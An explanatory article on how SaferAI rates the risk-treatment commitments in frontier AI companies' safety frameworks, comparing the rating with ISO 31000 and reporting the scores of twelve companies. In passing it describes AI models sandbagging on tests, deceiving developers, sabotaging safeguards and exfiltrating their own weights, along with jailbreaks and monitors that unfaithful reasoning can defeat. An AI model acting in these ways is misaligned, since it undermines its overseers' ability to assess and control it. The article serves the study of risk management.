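# Risk treatment in SaferAI's ratings of frontier AI safety frameworks

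## What does "risk treatment" mean in ISO 31000, and what did SaferAI change?

Risk treatment is the stage of risk management at which an organisation acts on the risks it has found. For example, a chemical company that has worked out how a storage tank might rupture can treat that risk by fitting a relief valve, moving the tank away from the offices or no longer storing the chemical. General risk standards use the term, above all ISO 31000. Since 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has also used it as a heading in its ratings of AI companies. SaferAI rates safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers of the most capable AI models set out how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It kept the ISO term but changed what the term covers.

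### The ISO definition and its seven options

ISO 31000 is a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of any size and in any sector. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good as well as bad.

Under ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), an organisation first sets its scope and the criteria by which it will judge risks. It then identifies risks by finding and describing them, analyses their likelihood and consequences, and evaluates them by comparing the results with the criteria to decide whether each risk is tolerable. Treatment comes next, followed by monitoring and review. At any stage, the organisation can return to an earlier one if it learns something new.

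Risk treatment is usually defined as a "process to modify risk". The definition comes from a vocabulary, ISO Guide 73:2009, and the first edition of ISO 31000 repeated it the same year. A 2007 ISO guideline, which the *Risk Treatment* page of the business-continuity wiki BCMpedia reproduces, had used the more concrete phrase "selecting and implementing measures to modify risk". The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 cut the list of defined terms from 29 to eight and dropped the definition of risk treatment, so anyone who quotes it from ISO 31000 is quoting the superseded edition. Clause 6.5 of the 2018 edition still covers the activity, which involves choosing among options, then preparing and carrying out treatment plans. The definition is now in a separate vocabulary, ISO 31073:2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an identical national adoption of that vocabulary, has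 the same wording and credits it to Guide 73.

The vocabulary lists seven things that treatment can involve. The AI examples below are illustrations and do not come from ISO.

- Avoiding the risk, by not starting or not continuing the activity behind it. A developer cancels a training run that it expects to produce a model with expert skill in virology.
- Taking or increasing risk to pursue an opportunity. A developer releases a stronger coding model, knowing that some users will turn it to hacking, because many more will use it to repair software.
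- Removing the source of the risk. Engineers strip papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data.
- Changing the likelihood. They train the model to refuse requests for help with an attack.
- Changing the consequences. The company gives software vendors early access to a new model, so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them and an attack does less damage.
- Sharing the risk with others, through contracts or financing. The company buys liability insurance.
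- Retaining the risk by informed decision. The board reads an estimate of the remaining danger and approves the release anyway.

*Three Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks* (2019), a guide from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), notes that an organisation can use several of these at once. The guide is for people whose job is to prevent injuries, so its list understandably omits taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. ISO also warns that treatment can create new risks. For example, a company that logs every conversation to catch misuse builds up a store of private data that someone could steal.

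Treatment is a process, and ISO calls the measures it produces controls. The 2009 edition defined a control as a measure that modifies risk. The 2018 edition widened this to a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", so a safeguard that only holds a risk steady now counts. For example, deciding that a chatbot needs a filter against bioweapons questions, paying for it and installing it are all part of treatment, while the filter itself is a control. ISO notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. This matters for AI because a company can complete its treatment plan and still have a filter that any determined user can get past. The risk left after treatment is called residual risk, and ISO says it can include risks that nobody has identified.

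### How SaferAI came to rate treatment

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies. Thirteen other developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI, agreed to publish theirs by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, released its first ratings in October 2024. Chow (2024) reported in *TIME* that xAI was rated worst and that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. The ratings had three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. They did not cover companies' internal governance, an omission SaferAI acknowledged and planned to fix.

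The fuller scheme came in February 2025. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, complained that the companies' policies generally neither built on nor cited the risk management literature, and that they departed from its norms without clear justification. The alternative they offered borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and it has four dimensions:

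- Risk identification covers known risks from the literature, a search for unknown ones, and step-by-step models of how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation sets the level of risk that a developer will not exceed and turns it into things that staff can measure.
- Risk treatment puts mitigations in place (security around the model, safeguards on its use, and positive evidence of safety once a model is dangerous) and checks that they keep working.
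- Risk governance settles who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it.

In the SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) turned the four dimensions into 65 criteria and applied them to twelve companies. No company scored above 34% overall.

### Risk tolerance and the two indicators

Risk treatment in SaferAI's sense depends on the preceding dimension, which sets its target. The target is the risk tolerance, the maximum level of risk a developer will accept. Campos and colleagues want developers to state it as a probability and a severity over a period, in the form "less than X% chance of $Y million in damage per year". If the severity can't be quantified, developers may describe it instead. Campos and colleagues give the example of a ceiling of 10% a year on the chance that a language model helps someone damage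 critical infrastructure.

Aviation has a mature example of an explicit risk tolerance: the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. No AI developer had set an explicit tolerance of the kind Campos and colleagues recommended when they wrote.

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a disaster directly on a model, so the framework uses two kinds of measurable proxies. A Key Risk Indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. Developers should also watch indicators outside the company, such as a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime. A Key Control Indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well the mitigations work. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold, which the developer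 must meet if the model crosses the KRI threshold.

Campos and colleagues illustrate the rule with a fictional example. A developer tolerates at most a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. The KRI is the model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, with a threshold of 60%. The KCI is the developer's security level on a RAND scale of how hard it is to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with a threshold of level 3. Once the model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer has to maintain at least level 3 security, because with anything weaker the yearly chance of that much damage would exceed 1%.

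Fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third. A developer that can manage only level 2 would have to keep its model below 60% on Cybench or acknowledge a tolerance above 1%. Campos and colleagues argue that, in practice, few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so the mitigations are largely fixed and a developer can mainly vary the model's capability.

The numbers in such a rule are supposed to come from risk models, in which experts estimate the probability of each step on the way to harm. A survey might ask them which hacking task a model would have to perform before a cybercrime group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. A benchmark built from such tasks would have a real-world meaning that ordinary benchmarks lack. Campos and colleagues concede that linking tasks to risk in this way is still difficult with current methods,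 so the figures of 60%, level 3 and 1% only illustrate the form of a rule and are not evidence about Cybench or any actual model.

The example also covers only part of the defence. Level 3 security protects the weights from theft, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to help with an attack. For that risk, the framework calls for a separate KCI on deployment, such as the number of conversations per month in which users bypass the model's safeguards.

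### Where the two definitions part

Campos and colleagues define risk treatment as "determining, implementing, and evaluating appropriate risk-reducing countermeasures", citing a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That entry is for *risk mitigation*, which NIST defines as "prioritizing, evaluating, and implementing the appropriate risk-reducing controls/countermeasures". One of the two versions on the page adds that mitigation is "a subset of Risk Response", and NIST's "risk response" is roughly what ISO means by risk treatment. A passage in the terminology collection of InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, describes mitigation as the response for the portion of risk that an organisation cannot accept, avoid, share or transfer. SaferAI's framework therefore uses ISO's term for the whole range of responses but defines it as NIST defines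 mitigation, which is only one of them.

| | ISO | Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Up or down | Down only |
| Stopping the activity | An option within treatment | A duty under analysis and evaluation |
| Sharing the risk | An option within treatment | No place |
| Retaining the risk | An option within treatment | Implied by the risk tolerance, under analysis and evaluation |
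| Monitoring | A separate step after treatment | Part of treatment |

Much of this follows from whose risk is being treated. ISO 31000 is about threats and opportunities for an organisation's own objectives, and insurance is a good way to handle those. If an AI company insures itself against lawsuits, it shares its financial risk, but that does not make patients any safer at a hospital that its model helped to hack. Retention has the same problem. ISO describes it as accepting the benefit of gain or the burden of loss from a risk, and when the burden would fall on the public, a company that "retains" the risk is accepting it on other people's behalf.

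SaferAI's scheme still allows risk to be retained, but that decision is made earlier, when the risk tolerance is set, since any risk below the tolerance is risk that somebody has agreed to accept. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer may "spend" on one capability or another in light of the expected benefits, which is close to ISO's option of taking risk in pursuit of an opportunity. SaferAI and ISO differ on who should decide how much risk to accept. ISO defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or an interested party to bear residual risk. Campos and colleagues define it as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept, which in principle regulators should set through democratically legitimate processes, and developers set their own only because no regulator yet does.

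Where the ratings place halting has more practical consequences for anyone reading them. If a developer cannot reach the required KCI threshold, it must put development on hold until it can. ISO would call this avoidance, the first of its seven treatment options. Campos and colleagues put the rule under analysis and evaluation, next to the thresholds that trigger it, and Stelling and colleagues keep commitments to pause in the same place. This is reasonable, because the if-then rule requires a halt when treatment has failed. But it means that even a firm promise to pause would not raise a company's risk treatment score, and a developer could score well without making one.

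SaferAI's definition of risk treatment is broader than ISO's because it includes monitoring. ISO gives monitoring and review their own clause, and they are also a separate step in the five-step outline that Campos and colleagues take from Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of risk management standards. Campos and colleagues include monitoring in treatment because, they argue, monitoring and mitigation together keep risk below the acceptable level. They also argue that AI differs from other industries in when the danger begins. An aircraft endangers people once it flies, but in their view a model could escape its developers' control during training, so measurement has to start well before release and continue after it. A company with excellent safeguards but no plan for checking them would satisfy a good part of ISO's clause on treatment but lose marks for treatment in SaferAI's ratings.

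### From "mitigation" to "treatment", and a case for going back

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, called the third dimension "risk mitigation". It already included containment measures, deployment measures and what SaferAI then called "assurance properties". By February 2025, SaferAI had renamed the dimension "risk treatment" and the properties "assurance processes". Campos and colleagues do not explain the new heading. They most likely wanted to align the framework with established risk management, where "treatment" is the normal name for the step. However, their definition of risk treatment still described risk mitigation.

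*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the general structure of ISO 31000 but calls the treatment stage "risk mitigation", deliberately excluding options such as transfer and acceptance that do not themselves reduce harm. It bases the content of this stage on ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, in which risk means the probability and severity of harm to people and the term used is "risk reduction". Decisions about accepting a risk or deploying a model belong in the evaluation stage, much as in SaferAI's scheme. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, one of the 2025 framework's two lead authors, is also an author of this paper, although it notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every part of it.

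Ziosi and colleagues have the better label for what SaferAI measures, at least for the mitigations themselves, but SaferAI's usage doesn't seriously conflict with the standards. According to ISO's vocabulary, treatments of negative consequences are sometimes called "risk mitigation", and individual disciplines may replace ISO's terms with their own. Usage elsewhere is looser still. The Philippine definition on Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment* page, which collects national definitions, lists four options for risk treatment, and the first, applying security controls, is itself called "risk treatment".

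## What must a company commit to under containment, deployment, assurance and monitoring?

Of SaferAI's 65 criteria, 21 concern risk treatment. Nine of these cover mitigations, with three each for containment measures, deployment measures and assurance processes. The other twelve cover monitoring. SaferAI's raters apply the criteria to the text of a company's safety framework, so the company must meet each one in writing.

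### Containment measures

Containment is meant to keep a model in its developer's possession. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on private machines without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Campos and colleagues' examples of containment measures include isolated storage for the weights, a strict list of the applications that may run, and programmes to catch disloyal insiders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of extracts from twelve frameworks by the nonprofit evaluator METR, includes further measures that Microsoft expects to need for its most dangerous class of model. These include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. Limiting bandwidth slows theft because the weights are so large. Copying a terabyte of them over a one-megabit-per-second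 connection would take about three months.

Three criteria apply to containment, and Stelling and colleagues use the same three for deployment. A company can earn full marks either by defining its measures and proving them in advance, or through strong outside verification alone. The criteria ask it to:

- Define the measures precisely for every KCI threshold, or required level of protection. The measures can be planned or already in place.
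- Prove in advance that the measures will reach that level. The proof has to come before the model crosses the matching KRI threshold, though evidence with a stated level of confidence will do. A company that has only a process for gathering such evidence can score at most 50%.
- Have outsiders verify the result, for example through a security audit, and explain how it picks experts who are qualified and independent.

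Companies need to do this early because, as Campos and colleagues point out, strong containment takes a long time to build, and a company that leaves safety work until just before a release will feel commercial pressure to cut it short.

Google DeepMind's framework names a security level for each dangerous capability but doesn't list the measures for reaching it, because the company expects them "to evolve substantially" (quoted by METR). That is a fair point about a young field, but the criterion accepts planned measures, and a company can revise a plan. Without a plan, an outsider knows which level the company is aiming for but can't judge whether the company can reach it.

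Strict proof is possible for some parts of a security system. Amazon's engineers write mathematical models of critical components, such as encryption and authorisation code, and prove that the software matches them. If a code update fails its proof, Amazon rejects it. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon partial credit because it could use this method to show in advance that its security is sufficient, although it has not yet done so for its own threshold. Even then, the proof would cover only the software, not the risk that an engineer with valid credentials takes a bribe.

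SaferAI's two papers define containment differently. In the 2025 framework, Campos and colleagues include confining an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, as a defence against loss of control. In the ratings, Stelling and colleagues describe containment as information security against theft and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. If an agent stays on the company's servers but breaks into someone else's website from there, containment has failed under the framework, but the break-in is neither theft nor self-exfiltration as the ratings describe them. A company could therefore plausibly score well on containment without explaining how it confines its agents.

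### Deployment measures

Deployment measures address misuse by people with legitimate access to a model, as well as accidents in ordinary use. Common measures are filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and checking who the customers are.

The three containment criteria also apply here, with a few additions. As an example of advance proof, Stelling and colleagues describe a company that cites experiments showing how much refusal training its model needs to resist 99.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The company must also decide beforehand what result would be good enough. Outside experts could verify the safeguards by attacking them, which is called red-teaming, and the company should publish their reports with sensitive details removed.

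Amazon's framework lists reasonable measures but does not define them precisely enough to meet the requirement. Amazon promises safeguards once a model reaches a "Critical Capability Threshold" and gives "examples of current safety mitigations", including reviewing training data, training the model to behave as intended, resisting malicious fine-tuning and responding to incidents. It also describes input moderation systems that "detect and either block or safely modify prompts" containing malicious material.

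Amazon has three such thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. It uses the same list of mitigations for all three, and the list also describes what Amazon does for models that have crossed none of them. A reader therefore can't tell what would change once a model crossed a threshold. A filter that catches questions about nerve agents won't do much about a model that can automate AI research. Stelling and colleagues gave the list 25% for precision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also assesses AI companies, found a similar fault in xAI's framework, whose mitigations don't correspond to its thresholds.

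According to METR, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, has four levels of deployment safeguards matched to its capability thresholds. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably. At level 4, the safeguards should withstand concerted attempts with state support. A company must also say how it will meet these targets, and Stelling and colleagues judged that G42 does so in detail for the first three levels but not for the fourth. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so the close match with SaferAI's approach is not surprising.

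The raters did not apply the requirement evenly. Amazon's list of security measures is not explicitly tied to its thresholds either, yet it received 90% for precision. Stelling and colleagues say they assumed that all of those measures apply to every current model and to any that crosses a threshold, but they could have assumed the same about the deployment list. The security list more likely scored higher because it is more detailed. Amazon's security appendix fills nearly three pages and names particular encryption standards. In practice, a sufficiently thorough list can score highly without being tied to capability levels.

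Legal requirements are weaker than SaferAI's criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they approach "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make more substantive commitments. They agree to name the attackers that their security should stop, and to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Neither of these provisions requires a company to prove, before a threshold is crossed, that a particular set of measures will be enough.

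### Assurance processes

Containment and deployment measures mostly restrain people, while assurance processes address possible harm by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their safeguards.

A developer can use tests to argue that a weak model can't carry out an attack, whatever it might be inclined to do, because it fails every task the attack would require. That argument stops working once the model passes, and it weakens if the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Campos and colleagues argue that from then on the developer needs positive evidence that a model able to cause harm won't do so.

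A safety case is one way to present such evidence. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, and Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument it can rest on:

- An inability argument holds that the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- A control argument holds that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability.
- An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

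Stelling and colleagues call a safety case a form of assurance process. But a safety case that argues only that a model is unable to cause harm wouldn't count under the 2025 definition, which applies once a model has dangerous capabilities. A company can also write safety cases about misuse, as Google DeepMind does for its deployment safeguards, without covering what the model might do on its own.

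The criteria for assurance are looser than those for containment because SaferAI accepts that the methods do not exist yet. A company has to say so if its current processes are insufficient. It should then state the capability level at which it will need better ones, explain why it expects to have them by then, and give technical milestones with dates based on forecasts of how fast its models will improve. This is difficult because research breakthroughs can't be scheduled, but a company that can't say when it will be ready still learns something important about how far it can safely develop its models.

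The company must also say how it will gather evidence that its methods work. It might use mathematical proof, or it might test whether a method detects flaws in "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw such as deceptiveness. The company must state and test its assumptions too. For example, a developer that reads a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions assumes that the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. If it doesn't, the check can pass a dangerous model.

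Campos and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong safety guarantees for large language models, though efforts to reach low levels of assurance were under way. One approach they name is interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, which would have to become good enough to detect deception reliably. Another is formal verification, the kind of proof that Amazon uses on its encryption code. It requires an exact statement of what the system must never do, and "never deceive anyone" is much harder to define exactly than the correct behaviour of an encryption algorithm.

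Stelling and colleagues found that, on assurance processes, the frameworks companies published in 2025 mostly described open research directions. OpenAI went furthest by listing properties that would make a model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but it gave no measurable thresholds for them. These documents only show what companies were prepared to promise in 2025, so researchers may have demonstrated a high-assurance process since.

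### Monitoring

A developer has to know when its model crosses a threshold, so monitoring starts with repeated capability tests. These tests should give an upper bound on what the model could do in an attacker's hands. If testers question a model that has learned to refuse, they may underestimate what it can do. The criteria therefore suggest testing a version without refusals, or one that the developer has fine-tuned for the dangerous task, and reporting details such as how much computing power the fine-tuning used.

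SaferAI wants companies to schedule these tests both by the calendar and by growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic's 2025 framework did both. According to the Future of Life Institute, it required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Testing by the calendar matters because a model can become more capable without a new training run, for example when someone connects it to better tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Companies should leave a safety margin for such gains and justify its size with forecasts. Stelling and colleagues add that the margin should reflect the type of model, since reasoning models often improve by spending more computing power on each answer.

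Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to leave a margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one hacking capability but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its mitigations.

Developers also have to keep checking that their mitigations work. A filter that stopped nearly everything at launch can fail a month later, once a new jailbreak spreads online. SaferAI asks for continuous tracking and for an analysis of how the tracking could miss a failure. For models under its ASL-3 safety standard, Anthropic commits to specifying in advance what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted range of risk. Google DeepMind says only that it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to more than they can Google DeepMind, although the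 Future of Life Institute notes that the ASL-3 measures describe broad outcomes and lack measurable protocols.

For both kinds of test, independent experts should review the methods and either repeat the tests or run them on the company's behalf. The company should publish its results and promptly notify the authorities if a model crosses a KRI threshold. It must also promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. Otherwise, a company could publish all its own results and still insist on editing an evaluator's criticism.

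The remaining criteria concern risks that the company did not foresee when it set its thresholds. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, the ability to take in a large amount of text at once. A developer might have judged a model safe because it learned little about pathogens in training, but users could then supply the missing knowledge by pasting in a stack of papers. SaferAI asks companies for a structured way to find such risks after release and a commitment to revise their risk models when they find one. Meta's framework provides for new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues point out that its process starts only when a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that made one difficult step much easier might not trigger it.

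### An invented case

Suppose that a developer called Northlake is planning a model called Heron. The company, the model and all the figures are invented.

Northlake will tolerate at most a 1% chance per year that Heron contributes to a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Its KRI threshold is a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark. If Heron crosses it, Northlake must meet two KCI thresholds: security level 3 for the weights, and safeguards that stop at least 95% of serious attempts at misuse. Experts estimated the risk that would remain:

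| Route to harm | Estimate with the required protection | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 2% chance of theft × 20% chance that the thieves cause an attack on this scale | 0.4% |
| Misuse by customers | 1,000 serious attempts × 5% that get through × 1 in 25,000 that cause an attack on this scale | 0.2% |
| Total | | 0.6% |

At security level 2, the experts put the chance of theft at 10%. The risk from theft alone would then be 2%, twice what Northlake tolerates.

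Northlake expects Heron to come close to the threshold, so it chooses its measures before training begins. For containment, it encrypts the weights, lets only twelve named employees access them, and restricts the bandwidth out of the building. For deployment, it combines refusal training with filters and identity checks for anyone who wants the advanced security tools.

Northlake then tests its safeguards by putting them on an older model and having testers make 2,000 attempts to get past them. The safeguards stop 1,940, or 97%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for attempts like these is probably between 96.2% and 97.7%, which is above the target. Meanwhile, an outside security firm spends six weeks trying to steal a dummy file of weights and fails. A second outside team attacks the filters and publishes its own report. These tests support Northlake's case only as far as the testers resemble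 real attackers, who may be more patient or inventive.

Late in training, Heron scores 57%. Northlake adds five points to allow for improvements in tools and prompting, and treats the threshold as crossed at 62%. It repeats the safeguard tests on Heron itself, gets 96% and releases the model. In other tests, Heron cannot sustain a long attack unless a person directs it. Northlake can therefore still use an inability argument about what Heron might do alone, and its framework specifies the test result that would invalidate that argument.

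Three months later, a new jailbreak spreads, and the safeguards stop only 88% of attempts in the monthly test. At that rate, the risk from misuse would be 0.48% a year and the total 0.88%. The total is still within the tolerance, but Northlake has missed its KCI threshold and lost most of its margin. It switches off the advanced security tools until a repaired filter passes the test, and it publishes the failed result.

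At six months, Northlake repeats the capability tests with the latest tools, and Heron scores 71%, so the five-point allowance was far too small. The experts had estimated that one successful attempt in 25,000 would lead to a major attack, but they had assumed a weaker model, and they now estimate one in 10,000. To keep the risk from misuse at 0.2%, the safeguards would have to stop 98% of attempts. Northlake has to choose stronger measures and again prove that they are sufficient, and the experts also have to revise their estimate for theft.

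## How is the score calculated, and how did twelve companies do?

SaferAI released ratings based on its 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The scores below are from the 2026 revision of the study by Stelling and colleagues but apply to frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not version 3, released in February 2026.

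The study covers the twelve companies that had published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

### From marks to a score

Each company receives one of seven marks on each criterion:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject |
| 25% | It addresses the subject in part, with few details |
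| 50% | It has a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | It has substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | It is comprehensive and covers unusual cases |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought that distinguishing no mention from a passing mention required more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

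One researcher gave the initial marks for risk treatment, risk identification and risk analysis, and a second gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks to check that they were well reasoned and consistent across companies. The team published its reasoning for all 780 marks, so a company that disagrees with one can see which passage it is based on.

Firm commitments score higher than optional ones. OpenAI, for example, says it will work with outsiders to test its safeguards if it considers this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". It received 25% on that criterion because it could decide that neither condition holds.

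The raters read only the frameworks. SaferAI's 2024 ratings had also counted research papers and the reports that companies publish with their models, which favoured companies that publish a lot. Such documents may also describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described a search for unforeseen risks in a 2022 paper, but gets no credit for it because its framework doesn't commit the company to repeating the search. Because of this change in scope, the 2024 scores can't be compared directly with the later ones.

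Risk treatment makes up 25% of the overall score. Half of the treatment score comes from mitigation measures and half from monitoring:

| Part | Share of treatment score | How the part is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 17.5% | Definition 60%, proof 40% |
| Deployment | 17.5% | Definition 60%, proof 40% |
| Assurance | 15% | Plans 40%, evidence 40%, assumptions 20% |
| Capability tests (KRIs) | 20% | Thoroughness 30%, frequency 25%, allowance for later improvements 15%, outside review 15%, outside replication 15% |
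| Checks on mitigations (KCIs) | 20% | Method 40%, outside review 30%, outside replication 30% |
| Openness about results | 5% | Sharing results 85%, not interfering with outside findings 15% |
| New risks after release | 5% | Finding them 50%, acting on them 50% |

For containment and deployment, a company's mark for outside verification replaces its combined mark for definition and proof if the verification mark is higher. This rule did not change any of the twelve companies' scores. None scored above 25% for outside verification, and those that scored above zero did better on definition and proof.

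Amazon's score shows how the weights work. Amazon received 90% for defining its containment measures and 50% for proving them, 25% each for defining and proving its deployment measures, and 10% for assurance overall.

- Containment: 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 50 = 74%
- Deployment: 0.60 × 25 + 0.40 × 25 = 25%
- All mitigation measures: 0.35 × 74 + 0.35 × 25 + 0.30 × 10 = about 38%
- Risk treatment, with monitoring at 8%: 0.50 × 38 + 0.50 × 8 = 23%

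Containment alone contributes 13 of those 23 points.

The published assurance scores don't quite follow from the published weights. OpenAI's marks of 25%, 50% and 10% should give 32%, but Stelling and colleagues report 30%. The scores of all twelve companies fit weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%, so even a company with full marks would apparently get 90% for assurance. Correcting the error would raise no company's treatment score by more than 0.4 points and would not change the ranking.

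### The twelve scores

| Company | Containment | Deployment | Assurance | All mitigation | Monitoring | Risk treatment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% | 14% | 32% | 51% | **41%** | 34% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 30% | 37% | 39% | **38%** | 33% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 5% | 27% | 29% | **28%** | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% | 22% | 29% | 24% | **27%** | 20% |
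| G42 | 34% | 30% | 2% | 23% | 25% | **24%** | 24% |
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 10% | 38% | 8% | **23%** | 18% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 8% | 15% | 24% | **20%** | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 19% | 7% | 19% | 9% | **14%** | 16% |
| Cohere | 19% | 15% | 0% | 12% | 12% | **12%** | 8% |
| Magic | 6% | 15% | 5% | 9% | 7% | **8%** | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 13% | **8%** | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% | 0% | 7% | 3% | **5%** | 16% |

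The median for risk treatment is 21%. That is low, but it is the highest median of the four dimensions.

Anthropic leads because of its monitoring score. Amazon and OpenAI both score higher on mitigation measures. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 41% to 38%, also depends heavily on one criterion, how often a company promises to test its models. Anthropic got 100% for committing to a schedule based on both time and computing power, while OpenAI got 0%. The criterion is worth five points of the treatment score, so with full marks on it OpenAI would lead with about 43%. OpenAI also received the highest mark of any company, 90%, for how thoroughly it tries to draw out a model's capabilities in testing. Anthropic's lead is therefore weak evidence that its approach to treatment is better than OpenAI's.

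Amazon has the opposite profile. Its treatment score of 23% combines the best containment score in the study with one of the worst monitoring scores. It describes its security in more detail than any other company, but it sets no schedule for testing its models and scored zero on all three criteria for checking that its mitigations still work.

Microsoft comes third on risk treatment despite an overall score of 18%. It links specific security measures to capability levels and promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, partly to see how much fine-tuning and new tools have improved them.

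At the bottom, xAI scored zero for containment because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". But it scored 22% on risk identification, better than most, and was the only company to publish a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. xAI had evidently thought about how its models could cause harm, but it committed to very little that would prevent that harm.

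With scores this low, a single promise can account for much of a company's total. Naver, a South Korean internet company, earned more than half of its 8% by promising to test its models every three months or whenever their performance rises sixfold.

Scores range from 0% to 74% on containment, but only from 10% to 40% on deployment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow established containment methods from cybersecurity but have no comparable tradition to draw on for safeguards against misuse of AI. Amazon's result fits this explanation, since the company was securing other companies' data in its cloud business long before it had powerful AI models to protect.

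No company scored more than 50% for defining its deployment measures. Among those that scored 50%, Anthropic and G42 gave too little detail at higher capability levels, OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to use them, and Google DeepMind named measures that its response "may include".

### Gaps that all or most companies share

No company scored above 50% for proving that any of its mitigations would be sufficient. Amazon reached 50% for containment because it can verify some of its security software mathematically. OpenAI reached 50% for assurance, but only for its list of desirable properties, which is not evidence that its models have them. The highest score for proving that deployment measures would be sufficient was 25%, which six companies shared.

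Assurance is the weakest part of treatment, with a median of 6%. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, and three scored zero. Google DeepMind did best on one of the three assurance criteria, with 50% for recognising that its methods rest on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do, though it did not spell out the assumptions behind particular methods.

Few companies promised to look for new kinds of risk after release, and nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for having a process to find them. Meta had the highest combined score, 63%, for finding such risks and acting on them, which helps explain why its monitoring score is well above its score for mitigation measures.

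All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The promise would place little burden on a company, but the scoring gives almost no reason to make it, because full marks would add only 0.75 points to the treatment score and about 0.2 points to the overall score.

### How high could a company score by copying its peers?

Stelling and colleagues estimated what is achievable now by calculating a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best mark earned by any of the twelve on each criterion. For risk treatment, the peer ceiling is 54%. A company with that score would have Amazon's security, Anthropic's testing schedule, OpenAI's methods for drawing out a model's abilities and Meta's process for dealing with new risks. The overall peer ceiling, across all four dimensions, is also 54%, although it appears as 51% in the study's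 conclusion, probably left over from an earlier draft.

The treatment ceiling should be about 57%, because Stelling and colleagues understate the ceiling for monitoring. They give it as 56%, but the best scores on its four parts are 71%, 50%, 77% and 63%, which average 62% under the published weights. Leaving out the part about new risks gives 56%. Companies' own scores include that part, so the mistake affects only the ceiling.

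Either figure is more than two and a half times the median, so most companies could raise their scores a great deal by adopting commitments that another company has already made. Stelling and colleagues say this suggests that low scores may reflect companies' choices and not just the limits of what is possible. They also raise the objection that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

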